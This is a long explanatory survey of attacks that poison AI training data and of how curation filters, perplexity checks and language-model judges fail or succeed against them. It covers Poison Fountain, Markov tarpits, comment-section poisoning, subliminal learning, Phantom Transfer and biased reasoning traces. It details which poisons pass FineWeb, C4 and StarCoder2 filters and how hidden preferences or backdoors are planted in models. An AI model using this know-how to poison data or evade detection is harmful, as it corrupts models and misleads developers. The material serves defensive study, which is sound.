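On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, the news started an argument about whether AI companies could filter out the poison. In *Poison Fountain*, a thread started by atomic128, one commenter suggested searching for known poison, and another replied that the text was different every time. A third, mapontosevenths, said detection was trivial anyway, because the poison would stand out by its entropy and KL divergence, and its n-gram counts would differ from those of English or ordinary code. They added that a developer could also ask a small language model whether the text made sense. Mapontosevenths expected the methods search engines used 20 years ago against automatically generated spam to catch most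 of it.

Elsewhere in the thread, someone proposed using a language model as the detector, and SpicyLemonZest replied that the poison was "not so easy to detect". The reply included a sample Python function meant to calculate how large the Earth looks from a satellite. The function gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 km instead of about 6,371 km, and it subtracts the satellite's altitude from the radius instead of adding it. It then tries to compute the angle whose sine is about 1.08, which doesn't exist, so the program stops with an error when run.

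Running the function would expose the mistake, but the code's statistics are close to those of correct code. If a language model gives the wrong minus sign a probability of 1%, the sign carries 6.6 bits of surprise. Ten such errors in a document of 1,000 tokens add at most 0.07 bits per token, which raises the perplexity by less than 5%. Averaging over a long page hides a few random tokens in the same way.

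Reddit users were just as divided. Zhang and colleagues read 43 threads containing testable claims about the output of such tools. Users asserted that the output would pass the filters in 11 threads and expected the filters to remove it in 16.

### Why Markov text sounds right and makes no sense

Markov chains generated the old spam that mapontosevenths had in mind, and they also generate the pages of Nepenthes. A Markov chain records which words follow each short run of words in a source text. It then generates new text by repeatedly picking one of the recorded next words at random.

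Suppose the source contains two sentences, "the captain of the ship was drunk" and "the engine of the ship was rebuilt". A Markov chain that picks each word based only on the previous two will follow "ship was" with "drunk" or "rebuilt" equally often, whether the sentence is about the captain or the engine. Half of its sentences will therefore say that the engine was drunk or that the captain was rebuilt.

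Every run of up to five words in "the engine of the ship was drunk" is as frequent in the source as in the generated text. A test that counts n-grams of five words or fewer therefore detects no difference, and the KL divergence from those counts is zero. In general, a chain with a memory of k words reproduces the source's frequencies for runs of up to k + 1 words. The text is plausible over runs of that length but becomes incoherent over longer ones, because nothing connects the end of a sentence to its beginning.

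A language model can use the whole sentence as context. If the subject is an engine, it might give "drunk" a probability of one in 1,000, or about 10 bits of surprise, while a model that uses only the words "ship was" would give it 1 bit. Perplexity under a modern language model should therefore separate Markov text from real prose even when n-gram counts do not.

### How the CISPA study tested the output

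Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the German information security research centre CISPA, requested 2,000 documents from Poison Fountain in August 2026. They sorted these into 968 texts and 1,003 pieces of code, and set aside 29 that were mixed or unreadable. They also generated 2,000 pages with Iocaine and 4,000 with Nepenthes, using a Markov chain trained on old books for 2,000 of the Nepenthes pages and one trained on web pages for the other 2,000.

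The study compared the filters' results on Poison Fountain with their results on five other sets of documents. It used 2,000 documents from FineWeb, a public training dataset of filtered web pages, and 2,000 from The Stack, a similar dataset of code. Documents that have passed one set of filters will naturally do well on the next, so the study also used 1,904 unfiltered responses from Common Crawl, the public web archive from which FineWeb and many other datasets come, and 2,000 unfiltered code files from 104 projects on GitHub, where programmers share their work. The fifth set, 2,000 pages of genuine technical documentation, made it possible to tell whether a filter rejected Poison Fountain's text because of its errors or its genre.

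The table shows what the main filters measure and what happened when Zhang and colleagues applied them.

| Filter | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher rules | Length, symbols, common words such as "the", and how many words contain a letter | Accept 98.3% of real web text, 36.3% of Iocaine and almost all of Nepenthes |
| Language identification | How confidently a classifier recognises English | Accepts 99.6% of Markov pages and 6.1% of Iocaine |
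| Perplexity | How predictable the text is to DistilGPT2, a small language model | Accepts about 1% of Nepenthes; median for Poison Fountain text is below FineWeb's |
| Code syntax | Whether a parser can read the program | 99.7% of Poison Fountain code is valid |
| Imports | Whether the libraries that a program loads can be found | 3.0% unresolved for Poison Fountain, 10.0% for The Stack |
| Standard-library names | Whether Python's own library contains the functions that a program uses | 3.4% of Poison Fountain's Python files name a missing one, against 3.8% of real files |

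Most of these filters were designed to remove rubbish, such as menus, lists of keywords and broken files. Iocaine's pages resemble that rubbish and fail the filters. Poison Fountain's code does at least as well as real code on all three tests of whether a program is well formed.

### What perplexity catches

Mapontosevenths was right about Markov text, provided the developer strips out the HTML before filtering. With the HTML removed, only 1.2% of the Nepenthes pages generated from books and 1.1% of those generated from web text passed the perplexity filter. With it left in, 68.1% of the book-based pages and 23.4% of the web-based ones passed, because HTML tags are highly predictable and lower the page's average surprise. Removing the tags roughly doubled the median perplexity, an increase of about one bit of surprise per token.

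Simpler statistics can be misleading, such as a standard measure of vocabulary that calculates how far a text runs on average before its words become repetitive. FineWeb scored 91 on this measure and the two Nepenthes collections scored 135 and 187, so a filter that favored varied vocabulary would have ranked the nonsense text from Nepenthes above FineWeb.

The prediction failed for Poison Fountain's text. Its median perplexity was 31, against 42 for FineWeb, so a filter that rejects surprising text would favour it over genuine web pages. It was also more predictable than FineWeb under two larger language models. This may be because documentation uses stock phrases and Poison Fountain reuses licence notices and other boilerplate from its sources.

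Reversing the filter would not help much. The gap between the medians is about 0.44 bits per token. For the poisoned exam questions in the BenchDoor experiments, a gap of 0.25 bits gave an AUROC of 0.586. If scores vary as much between documents here as they did there, a gap of 0.44 bits would give an AUROC of about 0.65, and many of the false alarms would be real documentation.

KL divergence could still be large, as it was for the stream of A's, because predictable text can have the wrong distribution. Zhang and colleagues did not measure KL divergence. Calculating it requires estimating the poison's distribution, which a developer could do by collecting thousands of documents from the feed. The developer would have to compare them with genuine documentation, because otherwise the test would mostly detect the genre.

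Mapontosevenths also assumed that AI companies already use such statistics. Outsiders can't check this because the companies don't publish their filters. But Zhang and colleagues reproduced three public pipelines for web text, and none of them filters by perplexity, the only statistic that reliably caught Nepenthes.

### What curation pipelines keep

A curation pipeline is the sequence of filters that turns crawled pages or code into a training dataset. For web text, Zhang and colleagues ran the pipelines behind FineWeb, the older C4 dataset and DCLM-baseline. All three extract the text from each page, identify its language and remove duplicates. FineWeb adds the Gopher rules and further rules about punctuation and repetition. C4 checks individual lines, for example whether they end with a punctuation mark, and rejects pages that contain certain words. DCLM-baseline ends with a classifier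 trained to recognise high-quality text.

| Documents | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
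| FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

The filters reject most of the unfiltered crawl, mainly because only about a quarter of it is English. FineWeb kept 33.2% of the crawl's pages that passed language identification, and C4 kept 46.8%. These pages are a fairer comparison for Poison Fountain's text, which passes FineWeb less often than they do and C4 slightly more often. DCLM-baseline rejects nearly everything, including 98.8% of FineWeb, so its low pass rates are weak evidence that it detects poison.

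FineWeb's rejections are also unrelated to errors. Of the Poison Fountain text that the pipelines removed, 97.2% failed the same Gopher rule, which rejects pages where too many words contain no letters. Documentation is full of numbers and symbols, and FineWeb kept even less of the genuine documentation than of the Poison Fountain text. FineWeb kept 27 of the 158 Poison Fountain texts that the researchers had checked for errors by hand, and 23 of those 27 (85%) were defective, compared with 70% before filtering. With so few texts, the increase could be chance.

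The classifiers trained to recognise quality did no better. One that rates educational value gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21 and FineWeb's 1.14. DCLM-baseline's classifier, used on its own, would keep 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. It would also keep 89.7% of Iocaine's pages, which contain no article, but earlier filters in the full pipeline remove those pages before the classifier scores them.

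The study filtered code with the pipeline from StarCoder2, a family of code models. The pipeline removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, 95.0% of the unfiltered GitHub files and 95.3% of The Stack. As a detector of poisoned code, it therefore has a true-positive rate of 6.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.0% on the unfiltered GitHub files, a difference that could be chance with samples of this size. Even if the difference is real, a rejection gives only about a third of a bit of evidence that a file is poisoned. SpicyLemonZest was right about the code, at least for filters that check only its form.

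The tarpit results depend heavily on page layout. Besides Nepenthes and Iocaine, Zhang and colleagues found a tarpit built by a blogger. FineWeb kept 69.1% of its pages and C4 kept 63.6%. To find out why, the researchers rebuilt the tarpit's page format, filled it with Markov text and changed one property at a time. With the same words, FineWeb kept 91.9% of the pages when paragraphs ended with a full stop and 16.4% when they didn't. This result applies to the rebuilt tarpit under FineWeb's rules, and DCLM-baseline rejected both versions completely.

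Other changes affected some pipelines but not others. Raising the number of links per page from five to 60 made no difference to FineWeb, which discards lists of links as navigation, but cut the share of pages that C4 kept from 49.2% to 28.6%. Even with five links, C4 rejected about half the pages because the Markov chain was trained on a nineteenth-century book about sexual selection and produced text containing words on C4's list of forbidden words.

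Poison that researchers designed to change a model passed the filters just as easily. Zhang and colleagues tested three published attacks: film reviews containing a rare trigger word, poisoned examples for code completion, and a backdoor in the data used to align a language model. In each case, the poisoned documents survived at a rate within 6.4 percentage points of their clean counterparts, and some did better because the added text made them longer. Only the perplexity filter responded to the trigger word in the reviews, and it removed just 3.4% more of them. ONION targets this kind of trigger.

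### Checking whether the content is right

Filters that examine form can't detect errors of fact or logic, so three of the researchers read 322 Poison Fountain documents to look for them. They marked a document as defective if it used a function that doesn't exist, misused a real one, stated a falsehood or contained broken logic. By majority vote, they judged 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text defective. The errors included a baseball team called the Fort Worth Astros, advice for a version of Python that doesn't exist, and a function that tried to save data only when it had none.

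After StarCoder2's filters, 65.2% of the remaining code was defective, so filtering had made practically no difference. The readers found no defect in the other third, which presumably does little harm. Ordinary GitHub code also contains bugs, but there is no comparable figure for it, so it is unknown how much worse Poison Fountain's code is.

The researchers then tried mapontosevenths' suggestion of asking a language model. They gave six models the same instructions as the human readers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

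κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kimi-K2, the best of the six models, agreed with the human verdict on 80% of documents. It judged 59.6% of them defective, while the humans judged 68.0% defective, so random verdicts at those rates would agree 53% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.57. The worst model scored 0.16. The human readers' agreement with one another was 0.92, measured with a version of kappa for several judges.

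By these figures, Kimi-K2 caught about 79% of the defective documents and flagged about 18% of the others. Its flag therefore provides roughly 2 bits of evidence, while finding 250 poisoned documents among 100 million takes about 19 bits. The models did best on errors they could check in one place, such as a false fact or a missing function, and worst on logic errors, which require following the whole document. Several of the six models were small or a year old, and stronger ones may do better, especially if they can run the code. The obstacle would then be the cost of running them on the billions of pages in a web-scale dataset.

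### From the web into a dataset

A document has no effect unless a crawler collects it, even if it would pass every filter. Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit for public addresses where people said they were running one of these tools, and found eight. They downloaded every page that Common Crawl had stored from those addresses between January and June 2026. Three of the eight addresses had supplied generated pages, totaling 564 different documents. Nepenthes generated 495, the blogger's tarpit 55 and Poison Fountain 14.

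The tools' developers run all three of those addresses. The other five yielded nothing. One site blocked AI crawlers, for example, and another built its text in the reader's browser, so the archive stored an empty page. The only independent Poison Fountain site among them did not appear in Common Crawl. The total also leaves out 4,353 generated pages from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, because nobody had mentioned them on Reddit.

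Ten of the 14 Poison Fountain documents were code, and all ten passed StarCoder2's filters. But StarCoder2 is trained on public code repositories, not Common Crawl, so someone would have to upload the code to a site like GitHub before it could enter the training data. At least one tool already automates the uploading.

A page stored in Common Crawl may never reach a dataset built from it. To see whether any Nepenthes pages had, the researchers searched two of the 2025 crawls in FineWeb, which together contain more than 443 million documents. Common Crawl had stored 36 Nepenthes pages in those crawls, and FineWeb contained one of them. In the laboratory, the FineWeb pipeline had kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages, so about 1.1 of the 36 would be expected to survive. The surviving page includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter rated the page as English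 with 98.5% confidence.

Poison can also arrive on somebody else's page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text posted in public comment sections would reach a training dataset. Their analysis, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

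= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%.

The first figure comes from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl. For the other two, Graf and colleagues worked on stored copies of pages, not live websites. They replaced real comments with their own text, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the pipeline of Dolma 3, another public dataset. With the original comments, 7.2% of pages passed the filters, compared with 5.5% with the poison. The filters assess each page as a whole, and a short comment hardly changes the page.

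If 0.13% of attempts succeed, getting 250 documents into the dataset takes about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible for automated software. The 0.13% rate is probably too high because it counts every page that shows comments, and in a larger sample only about 23% of such pages let people post without an account. If attackers can't post on the rest, the rate falls to about 0.03%. Spam filters on the websites would lower it further, and other pipelines may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

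The same analysis ruled out advertising as another route for poisoned text. Advertisers place text on pages they don't own, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. The adverts load separately in the reader's browser, so the crawler stores only an empty slot.

### Is there evidence of harm?

Nobody has published a test of a model trained on Poison Fountain's output. Zhang and colleagues did not train one, and the project's supporters rely on the experiment with 250 documents. Those documents all paired the same trigger with gibberish, but Poison Fountain has no trigger. A commenter on atomic128's thread asked how poison that changes every time could have any particular effect, and got no convincing answer.

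The audit makes this question harder to answer. Each defect the readers confirmed occurred only once in the 2,000 documents. A model trained on one wrong value for the Earth's radius is also trained on the right one thousands of times. The documents may still share types of error, such as inverted conditions or swapped operators, and enough such documents might make a model more likely to write code with those mistakes. That would be an indiscriminate attack, which usually requires a substantial share of the training data, far more than the fourteen archived documents.

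There is better evidence that consistent claims can influence a model. Graf and colleagues trained language models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing a small amount of poison, all of it favouring one company over a competitor, such as Citroen over Renault. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the poisoned preference than to its opposite. In the largest model, this share rose from 52.5% to 63.7% when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, and to 71.5% at 0.1%.

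Even a poisoning rate of 0.001% requires many comments. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the poison amounted to about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the filtering test. Most of the effect also disappeared when Graf and colleagues trained the model to follow instructions, as developers do before releasing a chatbot. After that training, the largest model's preference was only two or three percentage points higher than its clean counterpart's, too small a difference to mean much.

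Fluent poison survived rewriting by a language model better than strange text did, as in the BenchDoor experiments. After Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned pages, 65.3% still contained the claim that one company was better, but only 1.2% still contained a backdoor made of random characters.

The clearest public harm so far came through AI search rather than training. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) describes how the search engine's AI summaries reported that the US president had died of rabies. Members of a Reddit group unconnected with Poison Fountain had been posting false stories about rabies for AI systems to pick up. A search tool reads current pages when someone asks a question, so a few posts can affect its answer within days, and the error goes away once the tool stops reading them. One of the Hacker News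 commenters had predicted that poison would affect AI search more than training.

### Signals outside the text

A developer who can't judge a document by its words can still consider where it came from and how the website behaves. Near-duplicate detection is the most common check of this kind. The usual method, MinHash, treats each document as a set of short word sequences and estimates the overlap between two documents A and B,

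J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

without comparing them in full. It applies a random numbering to all possible sequences and notes the lowest number in each document. The two lowest numbers match with probability J, so the share of matches over many numberings estimates the overlap.

Removing duplicates works against tools that reuse their pages. The blogger's tarpit served one page under 13 different addresses, and deduplication removed 124 of its 179 stored pages. It removed only 16 of 525 pages from Nepenthes and Poison Fountain combined. Searching for known errors also fails, because the strings that recur in Poison Fountain's output are real function names and licence notices, which also occur in millions of harmless files. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect invented names by checking them against a large list of real ones, but the method wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine names.

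Because Poison Fountain generates every page afresh, a crawler that requests the same address twice receives two unrelated documents, whereas most ordinary pages change little from day to day. The service also returns generated content for every possible address, including robots.txt, the file that sets out which pages crawlers may visit. A normal site returns an error for a page that doesn't exist. A crawler can check for these behaviours without judging the text, but the checks can also flag legitimate sites, since news pages change often and some badly configured sites never return errors.

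The pattern of a site's links can help identify a maze. In the Iocaine test, the list of unvisited addresses kept growing throughout the crawl. Large shops and archives also produce long lists at first, so growth alone is weak evidence. But if the list keeps growing and nearly all the site's pages exceed the perplexity limit, the site is very likely a tarpit. As with other tests that group documents by source, false alarms are rarer than for single pages, because an ordinary site will practically never have 19 of 20 sampled pages above the limit.

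Detecting poisoned comments on ordinary pages requires other methods, because most of each page is genuine. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from successive crawls to see what visitors have added. A campaign like the one they simulated would also have to repeat its claim thousands of times, so a search for similar comments across unrelated websites might find it.

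A list of suspicious sites is less useful against Poison Fountain, because the poison can arrive from any website whose operator has installed it. A commenter on the Hacker News thread suggested that an AI company could also visit the site with a normal browser, as a reader would, and compare the page with what its crawler received. A large difference would expose the substitution. The company would then have to decide whether to train on the page it had obtained by posing as a reader or to leave the site out. Leaving it out would lose little usable data, since the crawler was getting only poison there, and would also satisfy any owner who only wanted to keep their work out of training data.

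## Poison that looks like clean data

Poison Fountain's text is fluent but false, and a careful reader can find the errors. Other poisons consist of genuine photographs or correct answers, so checking examples one at a time reveals no mistakes. Any pattern lies in how the examples relate to one another, or in associations that become visible only after a model has trained on the data.

### Changing which features occur together

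Suppose half the faces in a collection of photographs are smiling and half wear glasses, and the two features are independent. An attacker replaces some of the photographs so that smiles and glasses usually occur together, but half the faces are still smiling and half still wear glasses.

| | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Smile and glasses | 25% | 40% |
| Smile only | 25% | 10% |
| Glasses only | 25% | 10% |
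| Neither | 25% | 40% |
| Entropy of smiles | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Entropy of glasses | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Entropy of the two together | 2 bits | 1.72 bits |

Counting only smiles or only glasses gives the same frequency and entropy as before. The missing 0.28 bits in the last row is the mutual information between the features, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Because the clean features are independent, it also equals the KL divergence of the poisoned data from the clean data. A filter that scores one face at a time can't use this evidence, because the clean model assigns every combination the same surprisal, 2 bits.

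Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, study this kind of attack on image generators. Their attack adds a probability ε to "both features" and to "neither", and subtracts ε from each of the other two combinations. In the table, ε is 0.15. Each feature gains as much as it loses, so its own frequency can't change. If the features were independent and occurred with probabilities u and v, their correlation rises from 0 to

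ε / √(u(1 − u)v(1 − v)),

which is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 for the smiles and glasses. A negative ε can weaken or erase an association that exists in the clean data.

Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and Recipe1M, a collection of food photographs labelled with ingredients. They replaced training images with real, unedited held-out images that had the desired combination of features, then trained ten clean and ten poisoned generators for each test. They used classifiers to identify the features in the generated images.

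| Features | Generator | Correlation, clean | Correlation, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion-GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion-GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| High cheekbones, male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil, eggs | Diffusion-GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla, baking soda | Diffusion-GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

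All six changes were statistically significant, although the change for olive oil and eggs was tiny. The attack required a lot of poisoned data. For high cheekbones and maleness, Mohus and colleagues describe replacing 70,170 of the 121,599 training images, or 58%. When they varied the attacker's share of the data for open mouths and lipstick, the effect was significant only when that share exceeded 10%.

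The evidence that the attack is hard to notice is weaker than the proof about frequencies suggests. Mohus and colleagues found no significant change in how often the generators produced each feature. But across the 20 Diffusion-GAN models in one comparison, the share of faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51%, compared with 45% in the training data. With so much variation between models, only a very large shift would have been significant. They also describe image quality as nearly unchanged, but their tests show that both attacks significantly worsened it for Diffusion-GAN with CelebA. They argue that a real victim would have no clean generator for comparison.

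The largest replacement would also leave obvious traces in the training data. It removes every man without high cheekbones, so one cell of the two-by-two table would be empty. The held-out images are far too few to supply 70,170 different replacements, so the poisoned set would contain many duplicates. A smaller attack would avoid both problems but have less effect.

### The cost of checking every combination

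A defender who suspected smiles and glasses could expose the poison in the first table with about 100 photographs, which carry 28 bits of evidence on average. A defender who doesn't know which features to suspect has to check every combination. M features form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. They also form about 166 million groups of three.

Mohus and colleagues consider such checks infeasible in practice, but for labelled features, an ordinary computer can do them in minutes. Counting half a million pairs in 100,000 images takes about 50 billion simple steps. Searching that many pairs also requires about 19 more bits of evidence to keep false alarms as rare as they would be when checking one pair, and 70 more photographs would provide that evidence.

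Knowing which associations to expect is harder. Real features are rarely independent, and a natural link, such as the one between lipstick and gender, may be stronger than a planted one. An attacker can also choose a feature that nobody has labelled, such as a colour in the background, or spread the pattern over more than two features. For example, smiles and glasses might occur independently, each in half the faces, while hats appear exactly when a face has one but not both. Every pair of these features then looks independent, and the pattern shows up only when all three are counted together.

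Mohus and colleagues propose calculating the mutual information of every labelled pair, flagging the extreme values, and changing the data to make the flagged features independent. This would remove many genuine associations along with the planted ones, and could make the dataset much smaller. It could also miss an attack that erases an association, because the pair would then look ordinary. A small trusted dataset would help with both problems, because the defender could compare the two datasets to find pairs whose association had changed.

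### Subliminal learning

In text, the defender may not know what to count. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", although the training data never mentioned cats.

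Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also showed it in the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B. The effect almost disappeared when they trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o, which suggested that the teacher and student had to start from the same underlying model.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student whose parameters differ by a small amount δ. For a given input, let g be the vector of the output's sensitivities to each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·δ. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by η(g·δ)g, where η sets the size of the step. The component of this change in the teacher's direction is proportional to

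η(g·δ)²,

which is never negative. Training on any of the teacher's outputs, including numbers, therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher, and this may carry over preferences that have nothing to do with numbers. If the two models have different architectures, δ isn't defined and the argument fails. It is also only an approximation to the cat experiment, where the teacher's preference came from a prompt and not from a change in its parameters.

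*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* offers a narrower explanation. It attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. It therefore can't directly settle what causes the effect in the models where Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably.

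### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to more realistic data and found that it could work between unrelated models. They used Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions for teaching models to follow requests. A teacher model wrote the answers under instructions to be brief and to feel positively about a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom). A word filter with about 100 patterns for each target removed direct and indirect references to it. A language model then read each remaining example three times and removed any in which it detected even slight positive sentiment.

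The remaining examples look ordinary. In the dataset about the United Kingdom, the answer to "Explain what an API is" was "A software intermediary." Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the data, then asked each one 50 questions about its preferences, such as its favourite country or religion. The poisoned models often named the target, while models trained on answers the same teacher gave without the hidden preference almost never did. The attack worked in nearly all combinations of teacher, student and target, although GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective dataset about Stalin.

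They then tested filters on the poisoned data, some using information a defender could realistically have and others using far more. A word-frequency filter compared the data with a clean version of the same dataset. An informed judge, GPT-5.1-mini, was given the target, the method and examples of what to look for. A third defence had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer. The table gives results for GPT-4.1 trained on answers from the teacher Gemma-3, with random removal of 10% of the examples as the control.

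| Target | Poisoned examples flagged by informed judge | Attack success, random removal | Attack success, informed judge | Attack success, paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The word-frequency filter did no better. It flagged between 4.3% and 5.4% of the poisoned examples, and a version without the clean dataset flagged 3.6% of clean ones. Both kinds of filter had caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset that used a strange trigger word, so faulty filters don't explain the failure here.

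Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, but paraphrasing substantially affected some targets. For GPT-4.1 Mini, a smaller student model, it cut the success rate for Reagan from 78% to 24% and for Catholicism from 66% to 32%. For the United Kingdom, the rate rose from 36% to 52%. With only 50 questions per test, differences of 10 percentage points could be due to chance. Paraphrasing seems to remove part of the signal, but a developer couldn't rely on it.

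They also tested four detectors that look for outliers or clusters, including spectral signatures, and the attack survived all of them. This isn't surprising, because every example in these datasets came from the biased teacher, so there was no clean majority, as with unlearnable images. The detectors also used representations from a general-purpose sentence model that hadn't been trained on the poison, which made this a weaker test of spectral signatures than the original one.

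### Recognising a dataset without finding the poison

One result suggests that the poisoned datasets do have recognisable statistics. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on samples from the clean dataset and the four poisoned ones to predict which dataset a new example came from. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing every example that it didn't classify as clean stopped only the attack about Stalin.

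An accuracy of 30% is far too low for filtering single examples, but the evidence adds up over a dataset. In 1,000 examples, 30% correct answers would be about eight standard errors above chance. A defender with similar samples could therefore probably tell which of the five datasets they had, even if they couldn't say which examples distinguished it. Real defenders rarely have samples of the poison or a clean dataset from the same teacher. But the result shows that a poisoned dataset can defeat filters that remove individual examples and still differ statistically from a clean one as a whole.

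The attack also depends on the share of the dataset that is poisoned, more than on the number of poisoned examples. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. In the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues, the number mattered more, probably because the clean documents never contained the trigger and so didn't counteract the backdoor. A general preference has no trigger, so every clean answer may pull the model back towards its original views. A reader suggested this explanation in the comments on a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*.

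Nobody has identified what in the data transmits the preference. The attack still worked after the informed judge had removed recognisable examples, such as answers about Stalin that mentioned "forging ahead" or crushing dissent, and a list of party supplies in the British data that included "bin liners". Readers of an earlier post had noticed that the answers about Stalin often mentioned these themes, and suspected that such examples caused the whole effect. Answers to open-ended requests, such as telling a story, contributed more to the effect than answers to factual questions, which leave the teacher less freedom in what to write.

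Draganov and colleagues suggest that language models learn similar associations from similar text, so different models associate the same subtle choices of wording and framing with the target. This would explain why the effect crosses between model families and partly survives paraphrasing. Another of their results is harder to explain. When they changed a teacher's internal representations to make it favour the target, it wrote answers that openly praised the target, but these usually transferred the preference less well than the subtle answers did. In the comments on their follow-up post, they concede that they can't point to the poison in the data even when they know the target.

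The effect is also hard to predict. When three more models were trained on answers from Gemma-3, the share of responses naming Reagan was 96% for Qwen3-14B but 6% for Gemma-4-12B, a newer model from the same family as Gemma-3. For Catholicism, the share was 12% for Qwen3-14B and 38% for Gemma-4-12B. An attacker who didn't know which model would be trained on the data couldn't count on a strong result.

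Asking the trained model about its preferences worked better than filtering the data. In the ordinary Reagan attack, a GPT-5 judge reading answers to direct questions flagged something odd in 100% of tests of the poisoned model and 30% of tests of a clean one. Draganov and colleagues then made the preference conditional, so that mentioning Reagan increased the model's praise of Catholicism. Direct questions were much less effective against this version because the preference stayed mostly hidden unless a question mentioned Reagan.

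### Correct answers with biased reasoning

Developers also train models on reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned the traces but left the questions and correct answers unchanged. In one experiment, they added recommendations for an invented chemistry textbook to 10 of 1,000 traces. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the data recommended the book in 79% of its answers about chemistry study materials, and never when asked about other subjects.

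The bias could also carry over to a new subject. Chemistry traces that promoted a privacy service led the model to recommend it in 69% of answers about online privacy, although the training data contained no privacy questions. Teaching the model a false idea was harder, and it overstated the anonymity that such services provide in 22% of its answers. In the recommendation test, the model's scores on three reasoning benchmarks rose by more than ten percentage points, presumably because 99% of the dataset was good reasoning. As with BenchDoor, the improvement gives developers a reason to use the poisoned data.

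Chaudhari and colleagues tested two filters on 100 poisoned and 100 clean traces. A perplexity threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones, so a flagged trace was slightly more likely to be clean than poisoned. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how consistent each trace was. A threshold that flagged 2% of clean traces caught 4% of the poisoned ones. A threshold that flagged 14% of clean traces caught 41% of the poisoned traces in which the biased text had been added at the end, but only 18% of those in which a language model had blended it in. At that threshold, a flag provides about a third of a bit of evidence that a trace contains blended poison.

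The poisoned traces were all about organic chemistry, while the clean ones covered physics, mathematics, biology and crosswords, so the perplexity comparison mixes the effect of the poison with the difference between subjects. A clean set of chemistry traces would have given a fairer test. Both filters evaluate traces one at a time, so neither could detect that ten traces recommended the same unknown textbook. A search for names that recur across the dataset might have flagged the book, but it would also have flagged real textbooks, and it wouldn't help against a false idea worded differently in each trace.

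### Ordinary questions that expose other people's data

A poison can also look normal because the behaviour it teaches is harmless in itself. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied models trained on questions and answers contributed by the public. An attacker submits examples in which someone asks for a question about a topic and receives one. A model trained on these examples more readily answers such requests with other contributors' questions, which may be private or commercially valuable. In one test, the researchers could recover 2.4% of other contributors' questions almost word for word without the poison, and 8.4% after 100 poisoned examples were added to 5,040 ordinary ones.

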